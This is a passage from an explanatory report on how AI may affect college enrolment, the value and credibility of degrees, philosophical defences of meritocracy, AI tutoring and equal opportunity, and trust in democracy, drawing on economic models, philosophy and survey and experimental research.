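Both analyses show computer science shrinking, by 8% in a year according to EIG. They differ mainly over engineering, which is growing. EIG counts engineering as highly exposed to AI, while Lichtenberg describes it as less exposed, so its growth looks like a move towards AI-exposed work in EIG's analysis and away from it in Lichtenberg's.

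EIG's comparison also starts five years before ChatGPT, so earlier growth could hide a recent decline. In EIG's figures for 2024 to 2025 alone, enrolment grew more slowly in more exposed degrees, but the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students are clearly leaving computer science, but there is little sign yet that they are avoiding all highly exposed fields. They may be reacting to news about programmers rather than to exposure scores.

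In another Gallup and Lumina poll, 42% of bachelor's students said that AI had made them reconsider their choice of degree, and 16% said they had already changed their field of study. EIG points out that the pollsters didn't ask which way they moved. Some may have switched into fields where they expect to use AI more.

Changing majors is also different from giving up on college. Angelo reports that college enrolment is rising.

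### The education trap

Colleges decide what to teach in each major. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, argues that schools may respond to AI by teaching more of the wrong skills. AI can make a skill such as routine coding easier to teach while lowering what employers pay for it. The school sees the faster learning right away but sees the lower pay only years later.

In Peterson's model, a school divides students' time between two skills to maximise

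value of education = pay for skill A × amount of A learned + pay for skill B × amount of B learned

A short-sighted school uses today's pay, and a far-sighted one uses the pay that students will find when they graduate.

Suppose students have 100 hours to split between coding and negotiation. The amount they learn of each grows with the square root of the hours they spend on it, and both skills pay 1 per unit, so the best split is 50 hours each. AI then doubles how much coding students learn in a given number of hours, but by the time they graduate it has cut the pay for coding to 0.25 per unit.

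| School | Hours of coding | Hours of negotiation | Students' eventual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 80 | 20 | 8.9 |
| Keeps its old timetable | 50 | 50 | 10.6 |
| Far-sighted | 20 | 80 | 11.2 |

The short-sighted school's students end up earning 20% less than the far-sighted school's. They would have been better off if their school had never changed its timetable.

This depends on how far pay falls. If pay for coding fell by less than half in this example, the school would be right to teach more coding than before, but less than 80 hours. Peterson assumes that the fall in pay outweighs the gain in teaching and doesn't estimate either.

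There is also little evidence that the skills AI helps to teach are the same ones it replaces at work. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would help to teach various skills and had a language model rank how easily AI could replace those skills at work. The two sets of answers were moderately correlated across 90 skills. This is a reasonable motivation for a theoretical model, but it only measures expectations.

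Peterson adds that AI may keep students from developing persistence, which comes from struggling with hard problems. A school that cares mainly about test scores might not notice the loss.

The drop in computer science enrolment suggests that students, at least, aren't as short-sighted as the school in the model. But they could overreact. Economists have long used "cobweb" models to describe students who crowd into a well-paid field and find too many graduates there when they finish. The reverse can also happen, and a student who avoids computer science in 2026 might see a shortage of programmers in 2030.

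### Losing value or losing credibility

A degree's credibility and its financial value can change independently. If a university tests its translation students in person and without AI, its degree is still good evidence that someone can translate, but clients may pay less for translation because AI does it cheaply. Nursing students who had AI write their essays might know less than earlier graduates, which would make their degrees less credible, but hospitals would still have to hire people with nursing qualifications.

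If employers distrust degrees that students may have earned with AI, recent graduates should suffer, especially those from colleges with few supervised exams. Older graduates should keep their advantage because employers can see when they graduated. If AI has instead made certain skills less valuable, the losses should fall on people in the occupations that use those skills, including those without degrees.

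The evidence so far fits a loss in the monetary value of degrees better than a loss of trust in them. Employment has fallen among young people in jobs that are exposed to automation but where few workers have degrees, such as customer support, and distrust of degrees can't explain that. It also can't explain much of the recent fall in the college wage premium, because most working graduates finished college before ChatGPT existed.

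Public confidence in college has fallen. Angelo cites a 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults called a college education "very important", down from 70% in 2013, and an NBC poll in which a third of voters thought a four-year degree was worth the cost. Nine of the twelve years between 2013 and 2025 came before ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline.

These polls are also weak evidence of whether people trust degrees. People may trust a doctor's diploma even if they think college costs too much, and they may want their own children to go even if they think half the class cheated. To measure that trust, pollsters would need to ask whether people believe graduates did their own work.

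## Can merit still justify unequal rewards when machines do cognitive work?

Merit is still a good reason to choose one applicant over another. It becomes a weaker justification for large income differences as machines do more of the work, because income then depends more on who owns the machines. This doesn't show that graduates never deserved their higher pay. Philosophers disagreed about whether they did long before AI, and AI affects some of their arguments much more than others.

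### Why reward merit?

One defence of meritocracy is that people deserve rewards in proportion to what they contribute. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with three people who share 100 units of some good. If two are equally deserving and the third is twice as deserving, they should get 25, 25 and 50.

The political philosopher David Miller argues that people deserve income for providing goods and services that others want, and that talent and effort count only because they affect how much a person achieves. But he gives meritocracy just "two cheers", because he thinks need and equality matter more in other parts of life. For example, a surgeon could deserve higher pay than a hospital porter without deserving better medical care.

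In *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, Mulligan (2018) argues that justice consists entirely of giving people what they deserve, and that income should reward contributions that come from merit. On this view, a skilled lobbyist who wins a firm special treatment has merit of a kind but contributes nothing. A useless chief executive whose company thrives by luck deserves less than a brilliant one whose company fails because of unforeseeable events. The chief executive example fits the theory awkwardly, since the failed company may have contributed very little.

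The philosopher George Sher defends hiring on merit with an argument that does not depend on how much workers produce. He says that choosing applicants for their ability treats them as people whose actions matter, because it responds to skills they developed and choices they made. Hiring the boss's nephew because of the family tie ignores what all the applicants, including the nephew, have done.

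Many people who doubt that anyone deserves a high salary still support hiring on merit because it is efficient. Patients do better if the best surgeons operate. But as Adam Swift and Gordon Marshall point out, this argument justifies only the choice of who gets the job. The hospital may have to pay well to attract a good surgeon, but that is a practical reason for a high salary and doesn't show that the surgeon deserves it.

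### The case against meritocracy

Michael Young made the word "meritocracy" famous in 1958 with his satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy*. Its narrator defines merit as intelligence plus effort, so a lazy genius has none. He describes a society that sorts people by merit and is close to a populist revolt. Politicians later adopted the word as an ideal. Brouwer (2025) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Meritocracy* that Young was still urging politicians to stop using it in 2001.

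#### Unearned talent

John Rawls objected that nobody earns their talents. A clever person was born clever or grew up in a home that encouraged learning, and either way was lucky. Rawls would allow unequal pay only if it helped the worst-off. He would accept higher pay for surgeons if it persuaded more people to train and left the poorest patients better off, but not because surgeons deserve the money.

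Most meritocrats reply that some luck is acceptable. According to Brouwer, they typically let people benefit from native intelligence but not from rich parents. Why these two kinds of luck should be treated differently is unclear. But Rawls's objection applies to effort too, since perseverance may come from a good upbringing. Many people would find it harder to give up the idea that hard work deserves a reward than the idea that intelligence does.

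#### Elite training

In *The Meritocracy Trap* (2019), Daniel Markovits argues that rich parents now pass on their advantages largely through education. Years of expensive schooling make their children better at elite jobs, so opportunity is unequal long before anyone applies, and an employer who picks the best applicants without bias will still mostly pick rich ones.

In *The Aristocracy of Talent* (2021), Adrian Wooldridge defends meritocracy as an idea that people have used for centuries to fight aristocrats, nepotism and discrimination. If the rich have captured it, Wooldridge argues, the answer is to search harder for talent among the poor. Wooldridge and critics who say the rich have captured meritocracy could both be right. A scholarship exam is much fairer than reserving places for the sons of lords, but it doesn't make up for ten years of private tuition.

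#### Hubris and humiliation

Michael Sandel argues in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that even a perfect meritocracy would be harmful, because successful people would believe they owed their success entirely to themselves and everyone else would have to conclude that they deserved to fail. Sandel and Acemoglu agree in *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market*, a conversation published in March 2026, that higher taxes on the rich would not remove this attitude.

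Sandel therefore separates the distribution of money from what he calls contributive justice, which concerns who gets respect for what they contribute. Pay is a poor measure of contribution. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a chemistry teacher makes millions by producing illegal drugs, but nobody would say he contributes more to society than he did as a teacher.

Sugden (2022) replies in *Markets, merit and the dignity of labour* that judging the moral value of people's work would create humiliations of its own. Rosie cleans a hospital and Sally cleans a casino. If health care is more admirable than gambling, Rosie's work must be worth more than Sally's, even though they do it equally well, and a taxi driver would contribute more by driving Rosie to work than by driving Sally. Sugden also points out that even if health care matters more than slot machines overall, an extra day of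 cleaning in a hospital need not matter more than one in a casino.

Sugden thinks workers get dignity from making something that other people want enough to pay for, and from being able to pay for what they need. By this standard, Sally has as much dignity as Rosie. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to set wages by moral worth, but it doesn't defend the view that high earners are better people. Sugden also agrees with Sandel that politicians' talk of rising through hard work humiliates people whose skills are no longer in demand. Sugden's account of dignity is itself vulnerable to AI, because it depends on people having work that others will pay for.

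#### What people do only together

The objections from Rawls and Sandel don't rule out that some people contribute far more than others. In *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, Behrle questions whether individuals can take full credit for their contributions.

In Behrle's example, 100 people build a magical house that multiplies whatever they put inside it by 100. Each brings some mud or thatch, but no one person's share is needed to build it. Ninety-nine of them then put in one bushel of wheat they have grown and the last puts in ten, so they end up with 10,900 bushels.

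If the last worker had stayed away, there would have been 1,000 fewer bushels, compared with 100 fewer for any of the others. Paying people by the difference they make would therefore give the last worker ten times as much. But everyone helped equally to build the house, and without it the last worker would have had only ten bushels. The calculation leaves out the work of building the house because no single builder's absence would have changed the result.

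Behrle suggests that the worker and the group of builders each deserve roughly half the credit for every contribution. Splitting the builders' half equally would give the last worker about 555 bushels and each of the others about 105, or a little over 5 to 1.

Behrle argues that modern economies are similar. A programmer's work is worth so much partly because other people built the electricity grid, the internet and the businesses that need software. This would justify smaller pay gaps, but not equal pay. How much smaller is hard to say, because a real economy has nothing like the magical house, whose effect is easy to measure.

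### Whose contribution is it when AI does the work?

It was already difficult to separate a worker's contribution from that of the person who owns the tools, because a worker and a factory may each produce nothing without the other. Mulligan divides the credit using a method from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Each person's share is the average amount that output rises when they join, calculated over every order in which the people involved could have joined.

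The first column below shows Mulligan's example of one owner and two equally good workers. The second applies the same method to a hypothetical AI system that can do most of the work by itself.

| | Ordinary tools | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no workers | $0 | $30 |
| Output with one worker | $10 | $36 |
| Output with both workers | $17 | $39 |
| **Owner's contribution** | **$9** | **$35** |
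| **Each worker's contribution** | **$4** | **$2** |

The workers are as skilled and hard-working as before, and total output has more than doubled, but each worker's contribution has halved. If people deserve to be paid for what they contribute, these workers now deserve less.

The result depends on the AI being able to work alone. If it doubled output at every stage but still produced nothing without a worker, everyone's contribution would double. So AI's effect on what people deserve, like its effect on their pay, depends partly on whether it replaces or assists them.

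#### Does the owner deserve the money?

The owner's $35 measures what the AI system contributes. Mulligan holds that people deserve income from capital only if they bought it with money they deserved, in a society with equal opportunity. An engineer who saved part of a fair salary and invested it in an AI company could meet this test, but an heir with the same shares could not. Mulligan would have the state confiscate inheritances.

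As more income goes to the owners of AI, how they came to own it matters more. Milanović (2026), in an essay with Nils Gilman, *The End Of Upward Mobility*, reports that about 30% of the top tenth of American earners are in the top tenth for both pay and income from capital, a share that has grown since the early 1980s. People in the top tenth for both make up 3% of the population in the United States and less than 1% in Mexico.

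So well-paid Americans who lose their jobs to AI may still gain as shareholders, and some could say they earned the money they invested. But these figures don't show how much of their wealth came from wages and how much from parents or luck. An early investor in an AI company may also have judged technology only slightly better than someone who chose another company and lost everything.

Mulligan similarly argues that Katy Perry may be only a little better than singers who earn almost nothing, but she earns millions because everyone can listen to the same recording. Mulligan regards most of the difference as undeserved economic rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to keep someone doing the work. AI could spread this pattern to other professions. For example, if the best tax adviser can turn their methods into software that serves millions of people, the second-best adviser may have no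 clients.

AI could also remove some undeserved income. Mulligan cites an estimate by Dean Baker that rents from four sources, including professions that restrict competition, equal 6.2% to 8.5% of the American economy. If a lawyer can charge $400 for a simple contract only because the law keeps others from drafting it, and AI cuts the price to $20, the lawyer loses income that merit never justified. Some of the fall in graduates' pay could therefore bring rewards closer to merit.

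#### The people whose work trained the AI

Language models learn from the writing of millions of people, who are like the builders of Behrle's house. Removing one author's work would barely change the model, so paying each author for the difference they made would mean paying them almost nothing, even though the model could not exist without their combined writing.

Shapley's method averages what each author adds over every order in which authors could join the collection. This is fairer to individual authors, because in some orders they join while the collection is still small and add more to it. With millions of authors, the average could only be approximated. The problem is more personal at the customer support company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, where an AI tool learned from the best agents' conversations. Those agents could keep contributing to the company's output after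 they left, without being paid for it.

The idea that contribution deserves reward still holds, but it justifies less of the inequality in an economy where machines produce most of the output. A large income could come from other people's work, a lack of competition or an inheritance, even if the person who receives it is talented.

### Does it still pay to choose the best person?

If AI makes people's abilities matter less, employers lose less by hiring the wrong person. The two graduates from the earlier example write 8 and 12 reports a month without AI, and 13 and 14 with it. An employer who chooses the weaker one gets four fewer reports a month without AI, but only one fewer with it. An expensive search for the best applicant may no longer be worth the money, and a lottery among competent applicants would do little harm.

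The opposite can happen when one person supervises a lot of AI work. Suppose the better of two candidates for supervisor would wrongly approve 1% of faulty decisions and the other 2%. If the supervisor checks 100 faulty decisions a year, choosing the worse candidate leads to one more mistake. If AI increases the number to 10,000, the same choice leads to 100 more. The case for choosing carefully would then be stronger, though for far fewer jobs.

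The efficiency argument also gives people no priority over machines. If a machine makes better diagnoses than any doctor, an employer who cares only about results would have no reason to hire even the most deserving applicant.

Sher's argument holds up better, because it concerns how to treat people who compete for something. A university with 100 places and 1,000 applicants still has to choose, whatever machines can do, and choosing by family connections would still be insulting. But the university has to know what applicants did themselves, which is harder if AI wrote their essays. The argument also covers only who gets a place or a job, so it doesn't justify paying a programmer three times as much as a nurse.

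### Did graduates ever deserve their pay?

Even if AI makes intelligence less valuable, intelligence may still have been a good reason for high pay in the past. A medieval scribe who copied books quickly and accurately made a real contribution, and the invention of printing did not change that.

AI makes it more obvious that the value of an ability depends on circumstances. Acemoglu observes that physically strong people once had power over cleverer ones, and that today the reverse is true. Sandel makes the same point about basketball players, who would have been just as talented in Renaissance Italy but would have earned much less, because people there cared more about frescoes.

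When software can do cognitive work, people have more reason to decide what they mean by merit. An analyst's pay might fall from $40 an hour to $25 because software can do most of the job. Someone who thinks pay should reward contribution should accept the cut, since the analyst now contributes less. Someone who finds it unfair probably thinks pay should reward ability or effort, which haven't changed. When clever, hard-working people also contributed the most, people had less need to choose between these views.

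Mulligan imagines two equally good lemonade sellers on different streets, one of whom sells far more. The successful seller deserves more if she chose the better street through foresight, but not if she was just lucky. By this reasoning, an analyst and a plumber of equal merit deserve equal pay if luck alone determined whose work AI could do. Few people who chose a career in 2015 could have predicted which jobs AI would be able to do, so Mulligan's theory might require a good deal of redistribution from lucky workers to unlucky ones.

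#### Could merit mean something else?

People could keep the idea of merit but apply it to whatever machines do badly, which might include judgement. If AI supplies the analysis and people decide what to do with it, those who decide well could claim to deserve more. But good judgement also depends on upbringing and on getting the chance to practise, so the same objections apply. The claim would also last only until AI had better judgement than people.

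Caring for other people may keep its value longer, because some patients and parents will want a person even if a machine is as good. Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, warns that if relationships are the main thing people still have to offer, they may also be how people get jobs. A society that rewarded warmth and trust could favour people with the right friends, which is what hiring on merit was supposed to prevent.

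Effort seems the fairest basis for reward, because almost anyone can try hard. But employers can't easily measure it, and much effort achieves nothing. Mulligan gives the example of a gardener who tirelessly weeds a plot where nobody has planted anything. If machines did most of the useful work, paying people for effort could mean inventing hard tasks for them to do.

Writers also disagree about whether AI will make merit matter less to people. Bruenig hopes it will. Commonweal's *The Coming Hyper-Meritocracy* (2026) predicts instead that elites will use merit even more to justify inequality, and that a new populist revolt will follow.

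### Can AI tutoring make opportunity more equal?

AI could make society more meritocratic by giving everyone some of what only rich families could afford. If Markovits is right that expensive training gives rich children their advantage, a good, nearly free AI tutor should reduce it. Cheap legal or business advice from AI could also help people who don't know any lawyers or investors.

How much such a tutor would help children depends largely on how they use it. Cruces and colleagues cite experiments in which people who relied on AI instead of their own effort did worse once they had to work alone. A pupil who asks the tutor for answers might learn less than one who has no tutor.

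A teacher or parent who sits in on the lesson can make sure the pupil does the thinking. But rich families can already get good teachers and pay for extra help more easily, so a free tutor might help children who have plenty of support the most.

Pupils who already do well might gain the most from an AI tutor, as the more successful entrepreneurs in Kenya did from AI business advice. The tutor could then raise average scores and still make opportunity less equal.

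If tutoring raises a weak pupil's score from 40 to 45 and a strong pupil's from 60 to 70, both have learned more, but the gap between them has grown from 20 to 25. If only poor countries or poor schools have the tutor, their pupils could still catch up with richer ones elsewhere. To show that tutoring makes opportunity more equal, a study would need to compare rich and poor children who can both get it.

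Giving every child an excellent tutor would not create more places at Harvard. As Sugden notes, Harvard trades on the scarcity of its product. If every applicant's score rose by 100 points, the same people would get in. Tutoring can give poor children a better chance of a scarce place only if they improve more than rich children. What children learn would still be valuable in itself and would help them get jobs where employers hire everyone who is good enough.

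### What would protect the dignity of work?

Acemoglu tells Sandel that if AI displaces many workers, a basic income or shares in technology companies would not necessarily restore contributive justice. People would have money but might no longer feel needed. Acemoglu also worries that AI companies could come to control public debate, and that there may be too little time to respond.

*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes a common reply that people can find what they value about work elsewhere, often in better activities. Jacobs's survey, which Google DeepMind supported, gives some evidence for each side. A majority of workers would leave their job if guaranteed their current salary. But a fifth would stay even if offered up to 120% of it, and only a little over a quarter work mainly for the money.

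These answers probably understate what people would lose if AI replaced them. Someone who retires early on a full salary knows that their employer wanted them to stay, while someone whose job no longer exists doesn't have that reassurance and may find that friends and neighbours are in the same position. The survey's offer was also hypothetical, and people might choose differently if it were real.

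Sandel mainly hopes to change what AI does. He argues that the direction of technology "is not a fact of nature", and that technology could make workers more productive without replacing them if citizens rather than investors set the priorities. Acemoglu agrees in principle but says that AI is currently moving towards automation. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a technology will make workers more productive or replace them. Software that did the routine parts of accounting clerks' work raised their pay, while similar software in warehouses made clerks easier to replace.

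According to Sugden, *The Tyranny of Merit* makes three concrete proposals: a wage subsidy for low-paid workers, equal tax rates on capital gains and wages, and a tax on financial transactions. Sugden finds these modest, since the United States has subsidised low wages through the tax system since the 1970s, and many economists support equal tax rates for reasons unrelated to dignity.

Taxing wages and capital gains at the same rate would matter more if AI shifted income from workers to owners. If the government taxes wages at 30% and capital gains at 15%, it loses $15 for every $100 that shifts from wages to capital gains, just when more people may need help. A tax on financial transactions has much less to do with AI.

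The wage subsidy would work only while people still had paid jobs. If a decent living takes $20 an hour and employers pay $15, the government adds $5. If AI pushes the wage down to $8, the government has to add $12, which is most of the worker's income. The subsidy would still reward work, but workers might reasonably wonder whether anyone needed the work. Sandel wants citizens to debate which contributions deserve more recognition. Acemoglu fears that educated people would dominate that debate too, and points out that they already subsidise opera but not heavy metal.

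## Do disappointed graduates and fear of AI weaken trust in government?

Fear of AI probably weakens trust in democracy, at least for a while. In experiments in Britain and the United States, people shown a description of a future in which AI replaces jobs reported less trust in democracy than people shown one in which it creates them. There is less evidence about disappointed graduates. People who lost out to industrial robots, or who ended up in worse jobs than their upbringing led them to expect, have been more likely to vote for radical parties, but most of them had no degree.

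### When do people accept inequality?

Many people accept a pay gap if they think merit explains it and reject the same gap if they think luck does. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, tested this with real money. They hired 1,334 workers online for small tasks, paired them, and set aside $6 for one worker in each pair and nothing for the other. Then 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians, representative of adults in their countries, each decided how to divide one pair's money.

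Some of these people learned that a lottery had decided who got the $6, and others learned that it had gone to the more productive worker. A third group also had a lottery, but each dollar they gave to the loser cost the winner two dollars.

| Share who left both workers with equal pay | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Lottery, with costly transfers | 58.1% | 76.0% |
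| More productive worker got the $6 | 15.3% | 35.6% |

How much inequality people accepted depended heavily on its cause and only slightly on the cost of redistributing money. Norwegians accepted less inequality than Americans in all three groups.

Almås and colleagues used these choices to estimate the share of people who hold each of three views. Egalitarians, who split the money equally even when one worker has produced more, make up 15% of Americans and 36% of Norwegians. Libertarians, who let a lottery winner keep everything, make up 29% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians. Meritocrats, who accept a gap only when a difference in productivity caused it, make up 38% of Americans and 43% of Norwegians.

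If AI led everyone to believe that high pay is mostly luck, only meritocrats would have a reason to change their minds about unequal pay, because egalitarians already object to it and libertarians would accept it anyway. So even a complete loss of belief that rewards follow merit might turn fewer than four in ten Americans against unequal pay. That figure comes from a $6 experiment in which people knew exactly why one worker had earned more. In real life, people would disagree about the reason. One person might see a programmer who loses a job to AI as unlucky, while another might think the programmer should have learned something more useful.

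Americans with more education responded more strongly to the difference in productivity, although the evidence is borderline. If this is true, AI threatens the jobs of the Americans who care most about rewarding merit.

### Does belief in merit survive bad outcomes?

High inequality does not seem to stop people from believing in hard work. *The paradox of inequality* (Mijs, 2019) analysed surveys that asked 49,383 people in 23 countries between 1987 and 2012 how important hard work is for getting ahead. When the answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 100, people in a country as unequal as the United States scored about 12 points higher than similar people in a country as equal as Austria. The American average rose from 90 in 1987 to 96 in 2009, soon after the financial crisis, even though inequality had grown.

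Mijs suggests that rich and poor people in unequal countries live such separate lives that neither group sees how much family money matters. But Americans might have long believed in hard work for other reasons. Belief in hard work did not clearly change when inequality changed within a country between surveys. However, Mijs finds that people who grew up while inequality was rising believe in merit more strongly, which supports his explanation.

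The survey question is also a poor measure of whether people think the system is fair, because someone can believe that getting ahead takes both hard work and wealthy parents. Between 1987 and 2009, Americans came to attach more importance to hard work, but also to wealthy parents and connections.

By contrast, *The paradox of inequality that isn't* (Ehmes and Gangl, 2026) uses three decades of surveys from 39 democracies and finds no sign that people in more unequal countries believe more in merit. When inequality rises within a country, belief in merit falls moderately and the share of sceptics grows.

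According to AlphaGalileo's *Social Inequality Harms the Foundations of Society*, Mijs's study took account of whether people had risen or fallen compared with their fathers, while Ehmes and Gangl's considered only people's current position. Gangl argues that Mijs therefore answered a different question, about how people who have moved up or down see merit in equal and unequal societies.

Ehmes and Gangl's results are more useful for predicting the effect of AI because they concern changes within a country over time. But they don't necessarily imply that a falling college wage premium would weaken belief in merit, because a smaller premium reduces inequality unless AI also moves a lot of income to the owners of technology companies.

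Beliefs about merit can change quickly in extreme circumstances. In Poland, the hard-work score rose from 38 in 1987, under communism, to 82 in 1992, after communism collapsed. Because Poland replaced its whole economic system in those years, its example is weak evidence that such a rapid change is likely elsewhere.

Neither study follows people whose degrees failed to pay off. The closest evidence comes from Mijs, who found that people who had risen above their fathers' status believed in hard work more than people who had fallen below it. So a graduate who ends up in a worse job than a parent had might lose some faith in merit, even if the rest of the country doesn't.

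### Falling short of expectations

Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, studied how Germans vote when their careers fall short of what their childhood led them to expect. Few surveys record those expectations, so they trained a machine-learning model to predict people's occupational status from their father's education and job and from their own early circumstances, including school grades at 15. They then calculated

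shortfall = predicted status − actual status

If the model predicts a status score of 60 for a doctor's son and he works in a job that scores 45, his shortfall is 15, or about one standard deviation. The method was checked on a smaller group whom the survey had asked at 17 what job they wanted. Shortfalls based on their answers correlated strongly with those based on the model's predictions.

In the 2017 federal election, people whose shortfall was one standard deviation larger were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to abstain, and more likely by a similar amount to vote for a radical party. They were about 3 points less likely to support mainstream parties. These comparisons hold current income and education constant, so they don't just reflect differences between rich and poor. About 14% of the sample voted for radical parties, so an increase of a point or two is noticeable but not large.

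The radical right gained most clearly from disappointed voters, while the link with the radical left was weak and uncertain. The comparison is still a correlation, because something like poor health could both hold back someone's career and make them less likely to vote.

Shortfalls were much more common among people without a college degree, and education predicted support for the radical-right Alternative for Germany more strongly than disappointment did. Disappointed graduates may therefore react differently. Kurer and van Staalduinen expected people from privileged backgrounds to turn to the radical left, because a lawyer's child who has a degree but a poorly paid job may want a different economic system more than a return to the past.

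The measure also leaves out the expectations a degree creates. Suppose a cleaner's daughter studies computer science, expects to become a programmer and ends up on a help desk. Her job may have higher status than the model predicted from her childhood, so she would count as a success in the study even though she feels cheated. The graduates most disappointed by AI could include many like her.

### Too many graduates, too few jobs

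The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that unemployed people become more politically disruptive the more education they have. Campante and Chor's *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* applies this idea to the Arab Spring, the wave of protests that began in late 2010 and drove out the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya.

Eight of the 20 countries whose populations gained the most schooling between 1980 and 2010 belonged to the Arab League. In Tunisia and Egypt, where schooling rose sharply and unemployment was high, there were mass protests. Schooling also rose sharply in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but they had plenty of jobs and stayed mostly calm.

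Campante and Chor explain the pattern by the pay people lose when they protest. Education provides skills that are useful both at work and in politics, but people can't earn while they protest. Eight hours of protest cost $320 for a graduate who earns $40 an hour and $200 for a high school worker who earns $25. If everyone's pay halves, the cost falls by $160 for the graduate and $100 for the other worker, so the graduate's behaviour should change more. Graduates could therefore protest more even if nobody had changed their mind about merit.

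Campante and Chor also compared 40 countries, using surveys from 2005 to 2007 of people with at least some secondary education. Respondents were more willing to join lawful demonstrations in countries where schooling had grown quickly, but only where unemployment was also high. Campante and Chor caution that they haven't established the cause, and these countries differ in many other ways.

The Arab Spring is weak evidence about American graduates. The survey covers people who had only been to secondary school, and relatively few recent American graduates are unemployed. Joining a protest is also different from distrusting government in general. People may protest because they think a democratic government will listen. Campante and Chor's *The People Want the Fall of the Regime* links the unrest it studies to pressure for more democracy.

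#### Turchin's theory of elite overproduction

Turchin's warning about AI and people with advanced degrees comes from a broader theory. "Elite overproduction" means that a society has more people who want powerful or prestigious positions than it has positions. The theory holds that some of those who miss out then organise against the people who got in, and that this is most dangerous when ordinary people's living standards are also suffering and the state is short of money.

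AI could create a surplus of would-be elites even if the number of graduates doesn't grow. If 100 young lawyers compete for 80 good jobs, 20 are disappointed, but that rises to 60 if AI cuts the number of jobs to 40.

Many historians doubt that revolutions follow a general pattern like this. One difficulty is deciding who counts as a would-be elite. Nearly half of American workers have at least a bachelor's degree, and most of them presumably never expected to hold powerful positions. If researchers choose the definition after a crisis, they can nearly always find an elite that was too large.

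The American record also doesn't fit well with the idea that disappointed graduates turn against the government. The college wage premium rose during the 1960s, as campus protests grew, and fell during the 1970s, as they faded. The Vietnam War and the draft explain much of the rise and fall of the protests, so educated people can rebel for reasons that have little to do with their job prospects.

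In 2010 Turchin predicted that the United States would become much less stable around 2020. The prediction looks accurate in hindsight, but it doesn't show that elite overproduction was the cause, because people with quite different theories also worried about American politics.

Surveys of voters can't refute the theory either, because Turchin is mainly concerned with who leads a revolt. A few thousand capable, unemployed lawyers could matter a great deal if millions of other people were already angry. To test this, researchers would need to compare the leaders of new political movements with similar people who stayed out of politics, and see whether failed careers are more common among the leaders.

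### Robots and the radical right

The most direct evidence that automation affects voting comes from research on industrial robots. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examines voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

To measure how much robots had affected a person, Anelli and colleagues estimated which jobs someone with the same characteristics would probably have held before the robots arrived. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the person's country was adopting robots. A person's current job would be a misleading measure, because a man who would once have worked in a car factory may now deliver parcels, which few robots do.

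Support for the radical right was 3.5 percentage points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. This is a large difference, since average support was about 5%. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less likely to have a permanent job.

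The result held when the researchers accounted for hostility to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. But exposure to robots depends partly on age, sex and education, which also affect voting in many other ways. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the researchers separated those other influences from the effect of robots.

Most of the workers who lost out had low or middling skills. In the earlier paper *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) explain that robots and computers mostly benefited college graduates. They also found that left-wing parties gained nothing from voters' exposure to robots, even though other research shows that workers at risk of automation want the government to do more about inequality. They suggest that voters no longer believed the left's promises to compensate them, and that weaker unions had cut the connection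 between workers and left-wing parties.

People can also direct their anger about automation at others who have nothing to do with it. Anelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2019) in which participants planning layoffs proposed to dismiss more immigrants when the company was automating than when it was restructuring.

The exposure measure in this research includes people who never got the job they would once have had, and the payroll records described earlier show the same kind of loss among young Americans. If missing out on factory work changed how people vote, missing out on a first office job because of AI might too.

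### Does fear of AI lower trust in democracy?

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. The researchers began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaces more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after accounting for political views, attitudes to technology and personal background.

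The survey dates from 2021, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, so it measures attitudes from before ChatGPT. Europeans leaned slightly towards pessimism about jobs, with an average answer of 3.16 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. ScienceBlog calls this "well above" the midpoint, but the average would be the same if 84% of people had answered 3 and 16% had answered 4.

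*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* also found divided opinions. In its survey, 37.5% of respondents expected AI to have a range of bad economic effects, including lower wages and employment. Another 33.5% thought AI would complement workers' skills and benefit firms and consumers, and the rest were sceptical or unsure.

A correlation can't show whether fear of AI reduces satisfaction with democracy or whether dissatisfied people expect the worst from AI. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. They randomly showed each participant one of two futures, in which AI either replaces human labour or creates new jobs. In both countries, people who saw AI replacing labour reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically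 with AI's development.

The experiments assigned people to groups at random, which rules out the possibility that the first group was more distrustful to begin with, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. An earlier version of the paper had only one experiment, with 400 Americans, but the published version adds a much larger test and a second country.

The effect that ScienceBlog describes as "very large" doesn't show that AI has already seriously damaged democracy, because the experiments compare a gloomy message with a hopeful one, and the hopeful one may account for part of the difference. For example, if people normally rated their trust at 5 out of 10, but at 4.5 after the gloomy message and 6 after the hopeful one, the difference would be 1.5 points, and only 0.5 of it would come from fear.

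Participants also saw a single message, and its effect may not have lasted. Someone who answers questions about democracy immediately after reading a bleak scenario may feel differently the next day. But people who follow the news have seen similar messages for years, and repetition could make the effect last. Only a study that questioned people again weeks later, or followed them for years, could show whether it does.

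The participants may also have been describing how they would feel in the imagined future, so their trust in today's government may not have changed. The experiments didn't require participants to have lost a job, so they don't show how actually losing one to AI affects that trust.

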